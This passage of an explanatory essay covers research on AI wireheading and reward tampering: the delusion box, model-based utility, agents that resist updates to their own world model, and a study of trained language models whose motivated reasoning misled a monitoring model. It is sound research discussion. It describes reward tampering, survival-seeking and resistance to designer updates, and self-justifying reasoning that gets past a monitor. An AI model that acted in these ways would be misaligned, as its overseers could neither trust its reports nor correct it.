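Anna's comfort depends on not knowing that her belief is biased. An artificial agent may be able to get its reward without deceiving itself at all. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent choose its own observations. If the world would send the agent the observation *oᵉ*, the agent receives:

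```
o  =  d(oᵉ)
```

At first *d* changes nothing. But each of the agent's actions combines an ordinary action on the world with a new program for *d*. The household robot would have a delusion box if it could hang a screen in front of its camera and show itself any picture it chose.

Ring and Orseau considered four ideal agents, which differ in what they count as success:

| Agent | What counts as success | Does it use the box? |
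|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A high reward signal | Yes, to set the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that match its goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to produce a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many theories about its world as possible | Not consistently, since a picture it chose itself tells it nothing about the room |

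The case of the reinforcement-learning agent is the simplest to work through. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent's average reward without the box is *r*, and it thinks there is a probability *P* that the box exists. If it uses the box, it expects at least *P*, because a working box gives the maximum reward of 1. If it doesn't, it expects at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even supposing that a world without a box would give it the maximum. Using the box is better once:

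*P* > 1/(2 − *r*)

An agent that earns 0.6 by doing its job will therefore switch to the box by the time it is 71% sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as sure as it needs to be.

The goal-seeking agent needs less convincing, because each step of delay halves the value of success. If closing the door takes five steps and getting a picture of a closed door takes one, the picture is worth 16 times as much. The agent should therefore use the box once it thinks there is more than a 1 in 16 chance that the box will work.

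The knowledge-seeking agent is a poor solution for a household. It leaves its camera alone because its goal is to learn about everything, but the same goal would presumably lead it to count the books on the shelf before closing the door. Ring and Orseau's argument also covers only an agent that already knows how its world works, though they expect one that is still learning to behave similarly.

The reinforcement-learning agent has to replace only its reward signal, so "delusion" is a misleading word for what it does. It can still receive true information about everything else. It may know that the door is open but no longer have any reason to close it. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents do have to replace their true observations of the world, because their success depends on what they observe.

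The agent also remains active. Ring and Orseau suppose that the world can damage the agent's code, which would end its perfect rewards. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. A household robot of this kind would still act purposefully, recharging its battery, planning its route to the socket and keeping away from the stairs, but none of this would serve the household. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box.

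### Scoring a model of the world

One way to remove the box's attraction is to stop judging success by observations. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, begins with the example of his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on his model of the world rather than on what he can see at that moment, so watching a film about happy dogs would not lead him to judge his own dogs any happier.

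He proposes that an agent calculate utility in two steps. It first uses its observations and actions to infer a model of its surroundings, and then it calculates utility from the states in that model. In slightly simplified notation:

```
u(h)  =  Σ P(z | h) u(z)
```

Here *h* is the history of everything the agent has observed and done, and *z* is a possible history of the hidden states behind it. If the robot cares only about the door, and a closed door is worth 1, then *u*(*h*) is the probability that the door is closed, given *h*.

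The history has to include the robot's actions for this to work, because otherwise the robot could not tell the following two cases apart. If it pushes the door and then sees it closed, the best explanation is that the door is closed, so *u* might rise from 0.1 to 0.95. If it hangs up a picture of a closed door and then sees a closed door, the best explanation is the picture, so *u* stays at 0.1.

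Hibbard proves the result for a small artificial world with three hidden true-or-false variables. The agent can observe two of them and scores a point whenever it correctly signals the value of the third. The variables follow a regular pattern, but each step has a 1% chance of breaking it. The agent could overwrite its observations, but it would then miss the breaks, and its guesses about the third variable would get worse until they were no better than a coin toss. It therefore leaves its observations alone. Hibbard acknowledges that this is an example, not a proof about agents in general. He also notes that in a world with no random breaks, an agent that had learned the pattern would no longer need to look.

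The obvious objection is that the model can be wrong. A robot whose sensor is stuck on "closed" would calculate a high utility beside an open door. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard accepts that his proposal needs an accurate model, but says that an agent without one has simpler problems. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair defence of the proposal as a cure for self-delusion, but the robot would still leave the door open.

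The designer also has to refer to the door before the agent has learned what a door is. Hibbard proposes including a description of the door in the utility function. Once the agent has a model, it matches the description to something in that model. The description may match nothing or the wrong thing.

A further objection is that the agent might change the model itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse agents whose reward depends on their beliefs, and the analysis shows why it matters which model scores the future. Suppose the robot could rewrite its model so that it always inferred a closed door:

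| Model that scores the result | Push the door | Rewrite the model |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's present model | 0.95 | 0 |
| The model it will have afterwards | 0.95 | 1 |

A robot that uses its present model to evaluate a rewrite predicts that the rewritten model would leave it satisfied beside an open door, and scores that outcome 0. Everitt and colleagues' agents evaluate their plans this way. But models also change for good reasons, such as further training, and a new model may store the same belief differently. One model might store "90% closed, 10% open" as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might store it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number would then reward the robot for leaving the door open.

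Whether the agent has a reason to interfere with such changes depends on how it plans. If it takes into account that it will later act on a different model, it may have a reason to preserve its present one, possibly by resisting an update its designer wants. If it plans as though it will always act on its present model, it has no reason to influence the later one. This holds only if the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

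An agent with no reason to corrupt its model can still have an inaccurate model, or a reward function that misinterprets it. If the reward function classifies some unusual belief state as "door closed", the agent can earn its reward by getting into that state. Everitt and colleagues reply that the relation between the world and the agent's beliefs at least stays stable when the agent doesn't tamper with it, so a designer can hope to work out what the belief states mean. Their results concern what an agent has reason to do, and later experiments would have to show whether real learning systems behave accordingly.

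### When the shortcut pays

The storm, the delusion box and the rewritten model have a common structure. Suppose an agent can either push the door or leave it open and alter the belief or signal by which it judges success. Let *b* be the value to the agent of the belief or signal, and *v* the value of the closed door itself. Pushing works with probability *p* and takes an effort worth *k*. Altering the belief or signal works with probability *c* and takes no effort. If a successful push also produces the right belief, the two options are worth:

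```
push:    p(b + v) − k
alter:   cb
```

With invented figures and *k* = 0.1, the better option varies as follows:

| Situation | *b* | *v* | *p* | *c* | Push | Alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the door counts | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | **0.85** | 0 |
| Only the signal counts | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.85 | **1** |
| Both count | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | **1.8** | 1 |
| Both count, and the door is nearly jammed | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | **1** |
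| As above, but the agent can hardly reach the signal | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | **0.5** | 0.2 |

The shortcut therefore appears when the agent judges its success at least partly by the belief or signal, has enough control over the source of that belief or signal, and loses little by being wrong.

An agent can lose little by being wrong even when the true state matters a great deal to it. If Anna had no shutters and nowhere to go, she could not reduce the damage, so she would lose nothing by denying the storm. But the belief may persist after her options change. If a neighbour offers her spare shutters, she may turn them down because she no longer expects a storm.

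The calculation also includes only the agent's own losses. If the robot's score doesn't depend on burglaries, a burglary adds nothing to the calculated loss from a false belief, however much the household loses.

### Language models that argue for what they have learned to do

Psychologists use *motivated reasoning* for reasoning that works towards a conclusion the person wanted in advance. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, looked for something similar in language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They proceeded in three steps:

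1. *Train a tendency.* They took Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, and rewarded it for one kind of answer over ten rounds of training. There were five settings. In one, the rewarded answers complied with harmful requests. In the others, they favoured a safe option, a risky option, an immediate benefit, or a larger benefit later.
2. *Ask for the opposite.* They then gave the trained model a set of written principles that conflicted with what it had learned, such as choosing the option with the greatest long-term benefit.
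3. *Score the reasoning.* A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the written reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated).

As training went on, the models followed the principles less, and motivated reasoning increased on average in all five settings. In one case, the principles called for the best long-term option, but the model chose the immediate one and played down the later benefit, saying "I may not even need it in a year". When shown this kind of reasoning, a small monitoring model also approved some answers that it had rejected without it.

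The ratings seem reasonably reliable. One of the researchers rated 50 examples by hand and matched Gemini's score on 27 of them, and was within one point on 46. But the evidence comes from one small model and a single run of each experiment, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary.

The prompt may also have contributed to the effect. In the main version, the model had to state what it thought was the right answer before going through the principles. The models complied more on average when Howe and Carroll simply told them to follow the principles. Motivated reasoning usually still increased with training, though less smoothly. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), which gives language models questions from studies of people, distinguishes giving one's reasons from having to defend a position, and Howe and Carroll's main prompt arguably requires a defence.

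Howe and Carroll cite a similar result from Chua and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained on examples of harmful answers came to play down the danger in their written reasoning. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) examines confirmation bias in models that judge other agents' work, and compares its findings to written reasoning that defends a conclusion the model has already reached.

These models did not take the shortcut described above, however. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, the reward during training depended only on the model's answer, not on its reasoning. A model that chose the immediate benefit earned its reward whether or not it represented the later benefit as useless, so it had nothing to gain from a false belief. Howe and Carroll's explanation is that the model has to reconcile the objective from its training with the one from its instructions. The reasoning makes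 the trained answer look as though it follows the instructions.

"Belief" may therefore be the wrong word for what the ratings measure. Howe and Carroll distinguish whether a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning from whether that reasoning is biased towards a conclusion. A model could, as they point out, "sincerely believe its own distorted reasoning", or it could represent the later benefit accurately and play it down only to defend its choice. The ratings describe the text, which could be the same in both cases.

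One could tell a changed belief from a justification by asking the trained model about the same benefit in a setting where it has no choice to defend and no principles to satisfy. If it still underrates the benefit, and makes other decisions on that basis, there is some reason to think its belief has changed. If it answers accurately, the earlier reasoning was a justification. Engelmann and colleagues' participants were closer to this setting, because they had no earlier choice to defend and could earn money by being right. Their mistakes are therefore better evidence of a changed belief than anything the language models wrote.
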